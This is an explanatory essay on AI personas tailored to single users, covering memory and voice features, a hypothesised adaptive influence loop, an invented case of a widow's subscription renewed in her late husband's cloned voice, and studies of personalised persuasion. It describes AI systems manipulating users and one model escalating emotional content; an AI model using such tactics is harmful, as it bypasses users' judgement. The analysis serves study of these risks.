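# AI Personas Tailored to a Single User: Influence, Consent and Oversight

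## What is a persona tailored to one user, and how is it built?

A persona is the character that a conversational AI system presents: its name, appearance, voice, manner and claimed history. Every chatbot has one, even if it is bland. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has a default style that the company describes as clear and neutral, and people who don't change the settings all get much the same character. A tailored persona is fitted to one user. The user may tailor it by picking a voice or writing a description of the character, or the system may tailor it using what it has stored or inferred about that person.

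General assistants and companion apps both offer tailored personas. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, distinguishes them by what happens when a conversation ends. An assistant answers the question and the session closes, while a companion keeps the same character and continues the relationship. The products still differ in purpose in this way, but their features have converged. Assistants now keep memories for years, offer a choice of personalities and talk aloud. They also reach far more people than companion apps do. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

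### Appearance, voice, manner and remembered content

A product can tailor any one of these four layers and leave the rest generic.

The big assistants have tailored appearance less than any other part of the persona. Meta's assistant Muse, launched in the autumn of 2026, gained real-time voice calls in November, and Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* that its avatar changes expression to match the conversation. Only users in the United States have the feature so far. Matching expressions to the conversation is still far less tailored than designing a face for the user. Companion apps go further by letting users set the avatar's looks, gender and personality traits, as Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Amplifier Effect*. Replika, one such app, also offers video chat and sends "selfies" of the character, according to *Replika AI Companion*,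 a page in the Tools.us.org software directory.

Voice has advanced faster, and Muse users can choose from hundreds of voices. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a model designed to sound like a human conversation partner. Wright (2026), in *The Future Is Always Listening*, recalled the earlier controversy over an OpenAI voice that sounded a lot like the actor Scarlett Johansson. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了* that ChatGPT's two older voice modes will close on 11 December 2026 and their users will move automatically to the new one. Timing also matters, because a long pause before each answer makes it obvious that the speaker is a machine. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) reports a response time of under one second and a score of 97% on a test of how naturally a model handles pauses, turn-taking and interruptions, compared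 with 94.9% for GPT-Live-1.

A persona's manner covers its tone, warmth, humour and favourite phrases. ChatGPT users can keep the default or select Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI's help page gives answers to the same questions in each style. In one example, a user whose message was read an hour ago but not answered asks if they are overthinking it. The Efficient reply says they are assuming intent from silence. The Friendly reply says they probably are overthinking it, but that this is no moral failing, and compares the worry to a loose tooth that the mind keeps poking. The advice is about the same in both. OpenAI adds that changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. Users can also turn warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use up or down in a separate menu, which OpenAI describes in *Characteristics in ChatGPT*.

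Remembered content has changed the most since 2024. ChatGPT's first memory feature was a list of notes, which the model mostly added to when a user asked it to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that picks out what to keep from past conversations without being asked. The company announced a much stronger version in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the process also revises old entries, so that a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Users can open a summary of what the system has stored, correct it, and specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up. Chats are no longer the only source. *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026) reports that the voice mode now works with plugins for email, calendar and the workplace messaging service Slack.

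Companion apps sell memory as a feature. Replika's free plan covers around 100 messages, and Replika advertises "full memory" and unlimited chat for its $79.99-a-year plan. Character.AI users invent their own characters and can pin particular memories for a character to keep, according to the same directory's *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*.

A persona can also have a past of its own. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine a family that spends decades talking with a "generative ghost" of its late matriarch, a system trained on her diaries, messages and videos. It retells her stories and helps settle quarrels according to her principles. The closest existing products are griefbots, which imitate a particular dead person for the people who knew them. Leibo and colleagues think persistence makes such a system important, because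 an agent that keeps its state, recalls earlier conversations and adapts can matter to someone emotionally and financially in a way that a single exchange cannot.

### The methods

Most tailoring today is done by adding text to a language model's input. The model writes each reply from this input, and the user sees only some of it. The hidden text includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and anything else the software inserts. A choice such as "Friendly" can be just an extra paragraph in this hidden text. Users can also write such paragraphs themselves. In *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI invites them to state the tone, level of detail and focus they want.

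*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) shows how personal data gets into a prompt. The Google DeepMind team ran a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. Each participant first completed a survey, which took a median of 26 minutes, on demographics, psychological scales, life events and hobbies. For one group, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model turned the answers into a written portrait. A high score for "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges", and a 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task". The researchers put the portrait into the system prompt with guidance on how to use it. For another group, they inserted a summary of the person's earlier sessions, regenerated at the end of each day. A control group talked to a chatbot that kept nothing from one day to the next. In an earlier pilot, the team had noticed the model escalating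 the emotional content of some conversations and curbed this by rewriting the instructions, so the hidden text that carries a user's profile can also affect how emotional a conversation becomes.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer collects examples of the answers people prefer and trains the model further to produce more like them. In one variant, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict how much a given user will like an answer, then uses its scores to train the main model or select its answers. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred models fine-tuned on preference data to models that only had user information in the prompt, which gives developers a reason to fine-tune. But fine-tuning leaves users no notes to read and correct, because what the model learns about them is stored in its numerical weights.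 OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as supplying context to a conversation, which makes it a prompt method.

Voice cloning and avatar generation give a persona its voice and face. A cloning system uses recordings of a speaker to produce new sentences in that speaker's voice. An avatar generator animates a face so that the lips and expression follow the speech. Neither technique requires the person to cooperate or to be alive.

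### Who does the tailoring

Customisation is tailoring that the user chooses and can see, while personalisation is done by the system from what it knows or infers about the user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues define personalisation in nearly the same words. Product labels do not follow this distinction. ChatGPT's menu for choosing a personality is called "Personalization", though everything the user picks there is customisation.

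A single product can also combine the two. OpenAI warns that a saved memory can override the personality a user has selected. For example, someone who picks Quirky may get little quirkiness if a saved memory records that they prefer serious, professional answers. The user may have forgotten that memory, or a background process may have written it.

Even users who put the most work into building a companion depend on a model they don't control. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in ongoing romantic relationships with AI, recruited from a Chinese-language online community whose members design personas, compare settings and swap guides to writing prompts. Elsewhere, enthusiasts run characters on open-source programs such as SillyTavern, which have fewer restrictions than the commercial apps. But a companion's stored memory and underlying model are what make it seem like the same partner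 over time, and when a company updates the model, members of the Chinese-language community discuss why a partner's personality seems to have changed.

### The adaptation loop

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes "intellimorphic avatars", AI characters that alter themselves while the user talks to them to make that particular person more receptive to a message. They could change their gender, hair and eye colour, clothes, voice, accent, speech patterns and gestures. They could also blend hints of the user's own face into theirs, or borrow vocal features from a member of the user's family. Rosenberg's example is the short film *Privacy Lost* (2023), in which a husband, wife and son in a restaurant wear AI glasses and each see a different-looking server, who reads their expressions and sells each of them something extra.

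Rosenberg models the process on a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat switches the heater on or off until the reading matches the setting. In his version, a person takes the place of the house, and the setting is an "influence objective", such as a purchase that a sponsor wants. Cameras, microphones and eye-trackers take the place of the thermometer, and the avatar's conversation takes the place of the heater. The system tries to influence the person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. It needs some knowledge of the person to begin, so the full loop has five steps: collect signals, infer what persuades the person, change the persona, observe the response, and adjust.

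Collection is routine. ChatGPT builds its picture of a user from months or years of conversation, and plugins can add email and calendars.

AI systems already make inferences about users, though in a milder form than Rosenberg describes. OpenAI gives the example of a user who mentions living near San Francisco and later gets local suggestions without asking for them. Working out that the same user gives in to flattery, or to a persona of a gruff older man, is a different kind of inference. Rosenberg predicts that platforms will record which tactics work on each person, perhaps across a series of characters that the person believes are unconnected.

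A persona's words and the content it remembers change automatically, and Muse's avatar already adjusts its expression. In the products above, the user chooses the face and voice. An avatar that redesigns its own face or accent for its target remains a prediction.

Text-based systems routinely observe their users, because each reply goes into the history from which the system draws its next memories. Rosenberg notes that many immersive devices can already track facial expression, eye movement, posture and vital signs. He predicts that someone will use these readings to steer a sales conversation from moment to moment.

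How the system adjusts to the user depends on the goal its operator chooses. OpenAI evaluates its memory system on whether it carries useful context forward, respects the user's preferences and stays current, and one such test rewards the model for using the right facts about the user correctly. ChatGPT's memory is therefore a kind of feedback loop whose stated goal is helpfulness. A company could use much of the same machinery to increase renewals or lengthen sessions. Rosenberg's chapter largely describes what such systems could do, but it argues that companies will use them this way if advertising pays for the devices and regulators don't intervene.

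### Persuasion, manipulation and a widow's subscription

A persona can adapt to someone without manipulating them, as a tutor does when using goals per match to explain averages to a pupil who likes football. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a second Google DeepMind paper, treats persuasion as the broad category, covering any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

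An invented case illustrates these definitions. A widow's subscription to a film service runs out on Friday. In one version, the default assistant on her phone reminds her in a stock voice, "Your subscription ends on Friday. Would you like to renew it for another year?" In the other, the assistant has her late husband's voice. It first chats about the garden, using his pet name for her and trailing off before the end of a joke, as he did, then asks the same question, word for word. The price is the same in both versions, and declining is equally easy.

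Neither version uses coercion, a nudge or deception. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues distinguish the first two from manipulation and class deception as a form of it. Coercion would be a threat to delete her photographs unless she renews, a nudge would be a box already ticked, and deception would be a false warning that the price goes up tomorrow. The versions differ in voice, manner and remembered content, none of which is evidence about whether the films are worth the money. If she would decline the stock voice but accept her husband's, something other than reasons changed her decision.

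Whether that amounts to manipulation depends on facts missing from the conversation. If the company used his voice for the renewal call because it expected her to find refusal harder, that fits the definition well. If she built the persona herself from old voicemails, and it also reads her the weather and the shopping list, then the reminder came in his voice because everything does, and nobody was trying to bypass her judgement. The system may also have learned by trial and error that his voice produces renewals, without any employee deciding to use it that way, and then it is unclear whose act the word "deliberately" describes. The answer changes again if the subscription pays for the voice itself, since wanting to hear him is then a good reason to renew.

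Her answer doesn't settle the matter either. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, because it subverts the person's own deliberation. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the result is bad for the person. If the company did use his voice to weaken her judgement, it wronged her even if she said no, or said yes and watches a film every night.

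## Does a familiar face, voice or personality make people more trusting?

The widow's renewal reminder came in two versions, one in a stock voice and one in her husband's, with the same question at the end. Researchers have run this kind of comparison for more than two decades, keeping the message fixed and changing who appears to deliver it. In one well-known set, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) blended voters' own faces into photographs of the candidates they were about to judge (*Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*). Morphing software marks matching points on two faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and averages them in a chosen proportion. At 60% candidate and 40% voter, people took the picture for an unaltered photograph of the candidate. For comparison, the researchers also blended candidates with the faces of other voters, so that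 any preference had to come from the resemblance rather than the blending.

Three experiments tested whether voters favour a politician whose photograph has been altered to look slightly like them. In the first, held in the week of Florida's 2006 election for governor, voters elsewhere in the country saw the two candidates, and most didn't know either man. They preferred the candidate whose photograph included some of their own features. The second, held a week before the 2004 presidential election, used George W. Bush and John Kerry, whom everybody knew. Independents and weak partisans again leaned towards the candidate who looked a little like them, but strong partisans did not. The third used politicians who might run for president in 2008 and compared the effect of a similar face with the effects of shared party and policies. Party and policy mattered far more, though a similar face still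 helped candidates the voters didn't know. Nobody in any of the experiments reported seeing their own face.

So the effect is real, people don't notice it, and it is strongest when they have little other information, which is roughly the position of someone meeting a new persona. These findings make Rosenberg's prediction about avatars that borrow the user's features more plausible, at least for a first meeting.

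### Familiar or merely similar?

A person's own face is both similar and very familiar to them, so self-blending can't show which of the two matters. *A Tiger and a President* (Tanner and Maeng, 2012) used faces that American students knew well but were unlikely to resemble. In the first experiment, 109 students rated how trustworthy a man looked on a scale from −5 to +5. A stock photograph of a stranger blended with 35% of the golfer Tiger Woods's face averaged 1.75, against 0.95 for a control blended with the same amount of an unknown person of similar age and attractiveness. In a second experiment, with 179 students and the face of George W. Bush, the averages were 2.16 and 1.30. No student named Woods or Bush when asked whether the face looked like anyone famous.

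The most informative result came when Tanner and Maeng asked students how likely they would be to buy from a salesman whose photograph contained some of Tiger Woods's face. They questioned about half of the 319 participants in September 2009 and the rest that December, when a scandal about Woods happened to be all over the news. In September the Woods blend scored 1.46 and the control 1.04. In December the control scored 1.02, but the Woods blend fell to −0.11. The photograph hadn't changed, so the fall must have come from what people now felt about Woods, even though they didn't know they were looking at him.

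A familiar face therefore seems to carry over the general feeling, good or bad, that people have about its owner. This suggests that a loved one's face could make a user much more trusting of a tailored persona, while the face of a resented ex-husband could make her less trusting.

The Bush experiment fits this account less well. Students' trust in the blended face was almost uncorrelated with how trustworthy they thought Bush was. Tanner and Maeng argue that hidden resemblance gives access only to a rough sense of "approach" or "avoid", and speculate that Bush's link with the presidency may have made that sense positive. The result is still awkward, because students who distrusted Bush would presumably have had worse feelings about him in general.

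Nearly all these measures are ratings or stated intentions, but a 2002 experiment by DeBruine, which Tanner and Maeng describe, used a trust game played on a computer. Players were more willing to trust another player whose picture contained some of their own face.

### When likeness is eerie

The blending experiments used still images and hid the resemblance, whereas a talking persona moves, and users of a tailored one generally know whose face it has. Both differences make it easier for something to look wrong. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to artificial figures as they become more human-like, until the figures are almost but not quite human and suddenly seem eerie. This drop in warmth is called the uncanny valley.

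In *Face the Uncanny*, Weisman and Peña (2021) showed people a talking head with their own face. According to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, a review of 53 studies by Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), the face didn't lower trust directly. It made the head seem eerier, and people who found the head eerier tended to trust AI-generated messages less. This is weaker evidence than a direct fall in trust would be, because the researchers could choose who saw their own face but not who found the head eerie. People who already distrust AI may be quicker to find a talking head creepy.

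Other people's faces may be less of a problem than the user's own. Liu, Haque and Yumak (2025), in *I don't like my avatar*, recruited 22 people in pairs of classmates or co-workers, filmed them chatting, and made a realistic and a cartoonish animated avatar of each person. Everyone then watched avatars of themselves, their partner and a stranger. They rated their own as eerier than the stranger's. The partner's fell in between and was not statistically significantly different from the stranger's, though a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference. Companion apps and griefbots usually show the user someone else, so the partner's avatar is the closer comparison. Participants also found the realistic avatars eerier and less appealing than the cartoonish ones.

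Studies disagree on whether eeriness reduces trust. Of the 41 studies Alipour and colleagues found that tested the link, 17 reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that was indirect or held only under some conditions, and 10 reported no effect (some studies fell into two groups). Age was one of the conditions. In an experiment by Tu and colleagues with 255 people, younger and middle-aged adults trusted robot faces less as they became nearly human, but people over 60 trusted the more human-like faces more.

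However, Baake, Schmitt and Metag found in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, a study of 491 people, that more realistic avatars earned more trust when explaining science. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, which pools results from many experiments, also links realism to trust and attributes eeriness to missing detail and badly proportioned features.

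*Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* describes a hospital pilot in which patients watched a highly realistic avatar of their own physician. All of them found it trustworthy, and they rated its eeriness at 1.57 out of 5. Only half believed it was real, so the others trusted it without being fooled. But surgical patients have other reasons to trust their own surgeon, and the pilot can't separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of the avatar.

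Much of the discomfort people feel in the uncanny valley comes from stiff movement and poor detail, which developers are steadily fixing, so I don't read the dip in these results as a natural safeguard.

### A known voice

Yang, Guo and Mousas (2026), in *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents*, tailored face and voice together. In virtual reality, participants talked to two AI characters with the same knowledge of game development. One looked and sounded like a professor they knew, and the other was generic. Participants rated the familiar character as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable, according to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*. Guo said that a few distinctive features, such as thick black glasses, a beret or a characteristic hairstyle, were especially effective at creating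 a convincing likeness.

But the professor teaches game development, so a student who thinks a copy of him knows more about the subject than a stranger does is relying on his record as well as his face. That is reasonable if the student assumes the professor helped make the copy. The experiment would have better isolated the effect of familiarity if the character had talked about something outside his field.

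A test of voice alone found a much smaller effect. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate, from memory, someone they knew, and then rate an animated character that spoke once in a clone of that person's voice and once in a clone of an unfamiliar voice. The character's face and words stayed the same. If people associate a familiar voice with its owner's personality even when a character uses it, the character's ratings should be closer to the real person's in the familiar voice than in the unfamiliar one.

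In the first study, 17 students heard a clone of their lecturer's voice for about 14 seconds. The familiar voice brought the character closer to the lecturer on likeability and agreeableness, but not on competence or the other personality traits. The second study tested voice clones of two social media creators on 65 of their followers. Neither earlier effect reappeared. Of eight measures, including trust, only extraversion moved closer to the real person, and only slightly. Kuch and colleagues didn't correct for testing several measures. If the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in three even if the voice had no effect.

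The researchers conclude that a familiar voice reminds people of its owner but doesn't make them treat the character as that person. This is good evidence that a designer can't copy someone's personality by copying their voice. It is weaker evidence about influence, because the researchers didn't test whether people would comply with a request. A familiar voice might make listeners more compliant simply by stirring memories.

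### Can people tell?

Seventeen comments from participants in the second study mentioned recognising the familiar voice, often adding that it was close but not right. Five comments called the unfamiliar voice natural or pleasant, and only one said so of the familiar voice. Both voices were clones, so this difference probably arose because listeners knew how the familiar one should have sounded. Kuch and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people notice small errors of rhythm, timing and accent in voices they know well.

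This gives the people closest to someone the best chance of catching an imitation, but that advantage may not last. The study used two cloning systems, OpenVoice and XTTSv2, that are a few years old, and Guo said many of the clones in the Purdue work were quite faithful. Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from comments. They would have to play listeners real and cloned recordings of the same person and ask which was which.

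None of these voice experiments used the voice of someone the listener loves, such as a long-time spouse, which is the case that matters most for a tailored persona. The familiar people were a professor, a lecturer and two internet personalities. Kuch and colleagues do mention an audio-only study in which familiar voices stayed persuasive in emotionally charged situations despite technical flaws. They suspect that their own character's stiff face, and its poor match with the voice, made people more aware that something was off. A phone call would avoid this problem because the listener hears only the voice.

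Impostor calls combine these conditions. A fraudster calls a grandmother in a clone of her grandson's voice and says that he has been arrested and needs money. She pays because she believes that her grandson is on the line, and anyone who believed that would want to help. Even a very high success rate for such calls would show only that a clone can pass for the person. It would not show whether the widow is still affected by her husband's voice when she knows that he is dead and that a machine is producing it.

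An experiment could test this with consenting couples. Each person would hear advice about a small sum of their own money in a cloned voice, either their partner's or a stranger's, and would be told that the voice was cloned. The researchers would record what each person did with the money.

### Personality and opinions

Many people get on best with those who resemble them, which psychologists call similarity-attraction. Early experiments seemed to find the same effect with computer voices, as users preferred voices that sounded as introverted or extraverted as they were. But researchers had made those voices by adjusting settings such as pitch and speed, which may have produced caricatures of introverts and extraverts.

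In *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of real speakers, choosing the most introverted and most extraverted man and woman from an earlier study. Then 146 students listened to five-minute recordings of these voices reading a passage about job burnout. Students liked the extraverted woman's voice more than the introverted woman's, but the two men's voices scored about the same. Matching the voice to the listener's personality made no significant difference; more extraverted students didn't like the extraverted voices any better than other students did. Because there was only one speaker of each type, the difference between the women's scores may come more from other features of their voices than from their personalities.

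Personality can come through more fully in conversation than in a recording, and a study of conversations found a similar result. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 adults in Britain spend three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with OpenAI's GPT-5. Hidden instructions made the model outgoing or reserved and had it argue for or against the proposal. Introverts and extraverts trusted the outgoing model equally. Introverts trusted the reserved model less than extraverts did, the reverse of what similarity-attraction predicts. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved parties may struggle to keep a conversation going. The personalities were noticeable, since a second AI model that read 50 simulated conversations identified the intended one in 47.

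Shared opinions had a clearer effect. People rated a model that agreed with them as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. The correlations were modest (0.29 between support for a proposal and trust in the model that defended it) but appeared on every rating. A model that takes the user's side also says different things, so this effect goes beyond how the speaker is presented.

People also rated the agreeing model as more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of that gap may come from the way the study measured change. People who give a strong opinion on a questionnaire tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. This drift would make the disagreeing model look more persuasive than it was, and the agreeing model less. The study had no comparison group that talked about something unrelated, so it is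 hard to say how large this effect is. Either way, users are poor judges of whether a persona is influencing them.

### From a rating to a relationship

If researchers assign faces or voices at random and keep the words the same, they can attribute a difference in first impressions to the face or voice. They can't tell from a single rating how that difference would change over a year of conversations. A small effect might add up over hundreds of conversations, or it might wear off by the third.

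The experiments give some reason to expect the effect to wear off. Bailenson and colleagues found that faces had little influence once voters could judge by party or policy, and after a month with a persona, a user has much more than its face or voice to judge by, including the quality of its past advice. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted a more human-looking adviser more, but decided whether to follow its advice mainly by how good the advice was. Few studies check behaviour in this way. Of the 53 studies in the review, 46 relied entirely on what people reported, and none measured trust by how people behaved while using a live system.

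There is also reason to expect the opposite, since a stock voice that someone hears every night becomes familiar. If a familiar face or voice evokes what people feel about its owner, as the Woods experiment suggests, then a persona could gain this advantage over time without imitating anybody. Experiments lasting a few minutes can't detect this, because the familiarity has to exist before they start.

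A familiar voice may also influence people without making them more trusting. A widow might know that an AI with her late husband's voice is software, and rate its knowledge of film subscriptions poorly, but still renew hers because saying no to that voice feels unkind. A questionnaire about trust would not detect this effect.

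## Do arguments written for one person persuade more?

The experiments on faces and voices changed the speaker but not the message. A system with information about its user can also tailor just the message, choosing the reasons most likely to persuade that person. Political campaigners call this microtargeting. Someone used to have to write a different leaflet for each kind of voter, but a language model can write one for each individual voter at almost no cost.

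Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Two well-known papers reported clear gains, and a much larger one found almost none.

### Adverts for introverts, debates with GPT-4

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. They asked early OpenAI models to write messages for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone advert for someone "reserved and quiet" or a climate speech for someone who values loyalty. Participants judged the messages and filled in questionnaires about their personality or values, and they tended to prefer the messages that matched their own scores. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked most consistently for extraversion and openness to experience, and not at all for agreeableness.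 Telling people that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate an anonymous opponent online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. The software randomly assigned each person a side. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in half of the debates one side could see the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to pick persuasive arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

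In the main result, debating GPT-4 when it had the participant's personal data, rather than a human who didn't, raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself rose by a smaller percentage. If 30% of people ended above a given level of agreement after debating a human, about 44% would do so after debating the tailored GPT-4.

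The paper also reports that, excluding ties, the tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. Two equally persuasive debaters would each score 50%. The 64.4% figure is the 81.2% rise in another form, since that rise means odds of 1.812 to 1, and 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

Both numbers come from comparing a machine that has personal data with a human who has none, so they can't show how much the data contributed. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% over a human, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives a rise of about 49% in the odds from adding the data to GPT-4. The original paper called that difference significant (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected value is P = 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from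 a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise, which is equivalent to winning between 49% and 69% of debates.

After the correction, the best estimate is still that tailoring produced a sizeable gain, but the paper can no longer be taken as proof that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues think they had too few debates to measure the gain precisely. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which came out a month after the correction, still cites the 64.4% and the 81.2% as if they were separate findings and calls personalisation a decisive factor.

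### A much larger test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the model shifted opinions by 9.4 percentage points.

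The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. The simplest was to add the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it to the prompt. The second was to fine-tune models on past conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine other items, such as age, party and how much the issue mattered to the person. The third used a reward model trained to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In a random half of conversations, the reward model also received the personal information.

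Averaged over all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 pp, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than 1 pp. Other changes in the same experiments did far more:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Giving the system information about the person | 0.43 pp |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 pp |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 pp |
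| Using a reward model to choose replies (open-source models) | 2.32 pp |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 pp |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 pp |

The two GPT-4o versions differed in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. The reward model helped commercial models less, by 0.63 percentage points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar to give it much to choose from.

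Models persuaded most when they made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 percentage points, so personalizing an argument added about as much as one or two extra claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Rational persuasion needs trustworthy evidence, so a model can fall short of it even when its arguments sound factual.

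The 0.43 pp figure doesn't include tailoring that happens during the conversation. Someone who talks to an untailored model for nine minutes tells it what they object to, and it answers those objections. A profile adds only what the model can't learn by talking to them. Some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message may therefore come from this tailoring, though a conversation also has room for more facts.

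### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Most of Matz and colleagues' studies compared a message that matched the reader with one written for the opposite type of person. If an extravert prefers the iPhone advert written for extraverts, that advert may have persuaded her, or the one written for introverts may have put her off. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

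Only their last study used generic adverts for comparison. They invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both aimed at the person's most pronounced trait. People who first saw the tailored Rome advert said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For the sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not statistically significant.

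In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested short messages written by GPT-4 on four American policy issues. Messages tailored to the reader's real attributes shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 3.12 for messages tailored to false attributes and 6.20 for untailored messages. Tailoring to real attributes therefore seems to persuade more than tailoring to false ones but less than not tailoring at all, though neither difference was statistically significant across the four issues.

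On one issue, support for NATO, the correctly tailored messages differed significantly from both the wrongly tailored and the generic ones. They gained 5.62 percentage points, compared with 0.96 for the wrongly tailored messages and 8.37 for the generic ones. A researcher would therefore have judged tailoring a success if they had compared the correctly tailored messages only with the wrongly tailored ones, but a failure if they had compared them only with the generic ones.

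*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) made the same three-way comparison with real money. Participants saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, right-wing, religious man might see an appeal meant for a young, left-wing woman with no religion. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities.

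In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts tailored to the wrong person raised less than generic ones, and correct tailoring brought no significant gain. The evidence for any effect of tailoring weakened to P = 0.07 when the researchers looked at how each donor divided the money. In the second experiment, with 642 people, wrongly tailored posts did about as well as generic ones, drawing 11.0% and 11.1% of the bonus, while correctly tailored posts drew 13.7%.

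Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the human posts in the second came from new writers, who were paid to appeal to people like themselves. The change of writers could explain the new gain from tailoring, although tailoring did not help the human posts significantly more than the AI posts. The gain over a generic post was also tiny, at about a quarter of a cent.

Some experiments had no untailored group. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot knew the participant's political preferences. A later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when Lin and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with an untailored group, they found no significant difference. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated a language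 model. The model was more persuasive than fixed human-written arguments when it combined personal arguments with invented statistics in a live debate, but this comparison can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effects of the statistics and the live format.

When researchers compare tailored arguments with good generic ones, tailoring usually adds little or no persuasive effect. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Rome advert and the second donation experiment are exceptions.

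### Knowing more about the person

Teeny and Matz offered a different explanation in a letter about the GPT-4 experiment, arguing that demographic facts were too crude and that tailoring to personality or moral values would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain this information. They agreed, however, that richer data or better methods might succeed where theirs had not.

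So far, more data has not helped much. In the GPT-4 experiment, messages using nine attributes did no better than messages using one. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the person's own reasons for an opinion, which ought to be more useful in an argument than a score for extraversion, but gained less than 1 percentage point. However, neither team tested personality. The best evidence for Teeny and Matz's view is the Rome advert, but the sneaker advert used the same kind of data without a clear effect.

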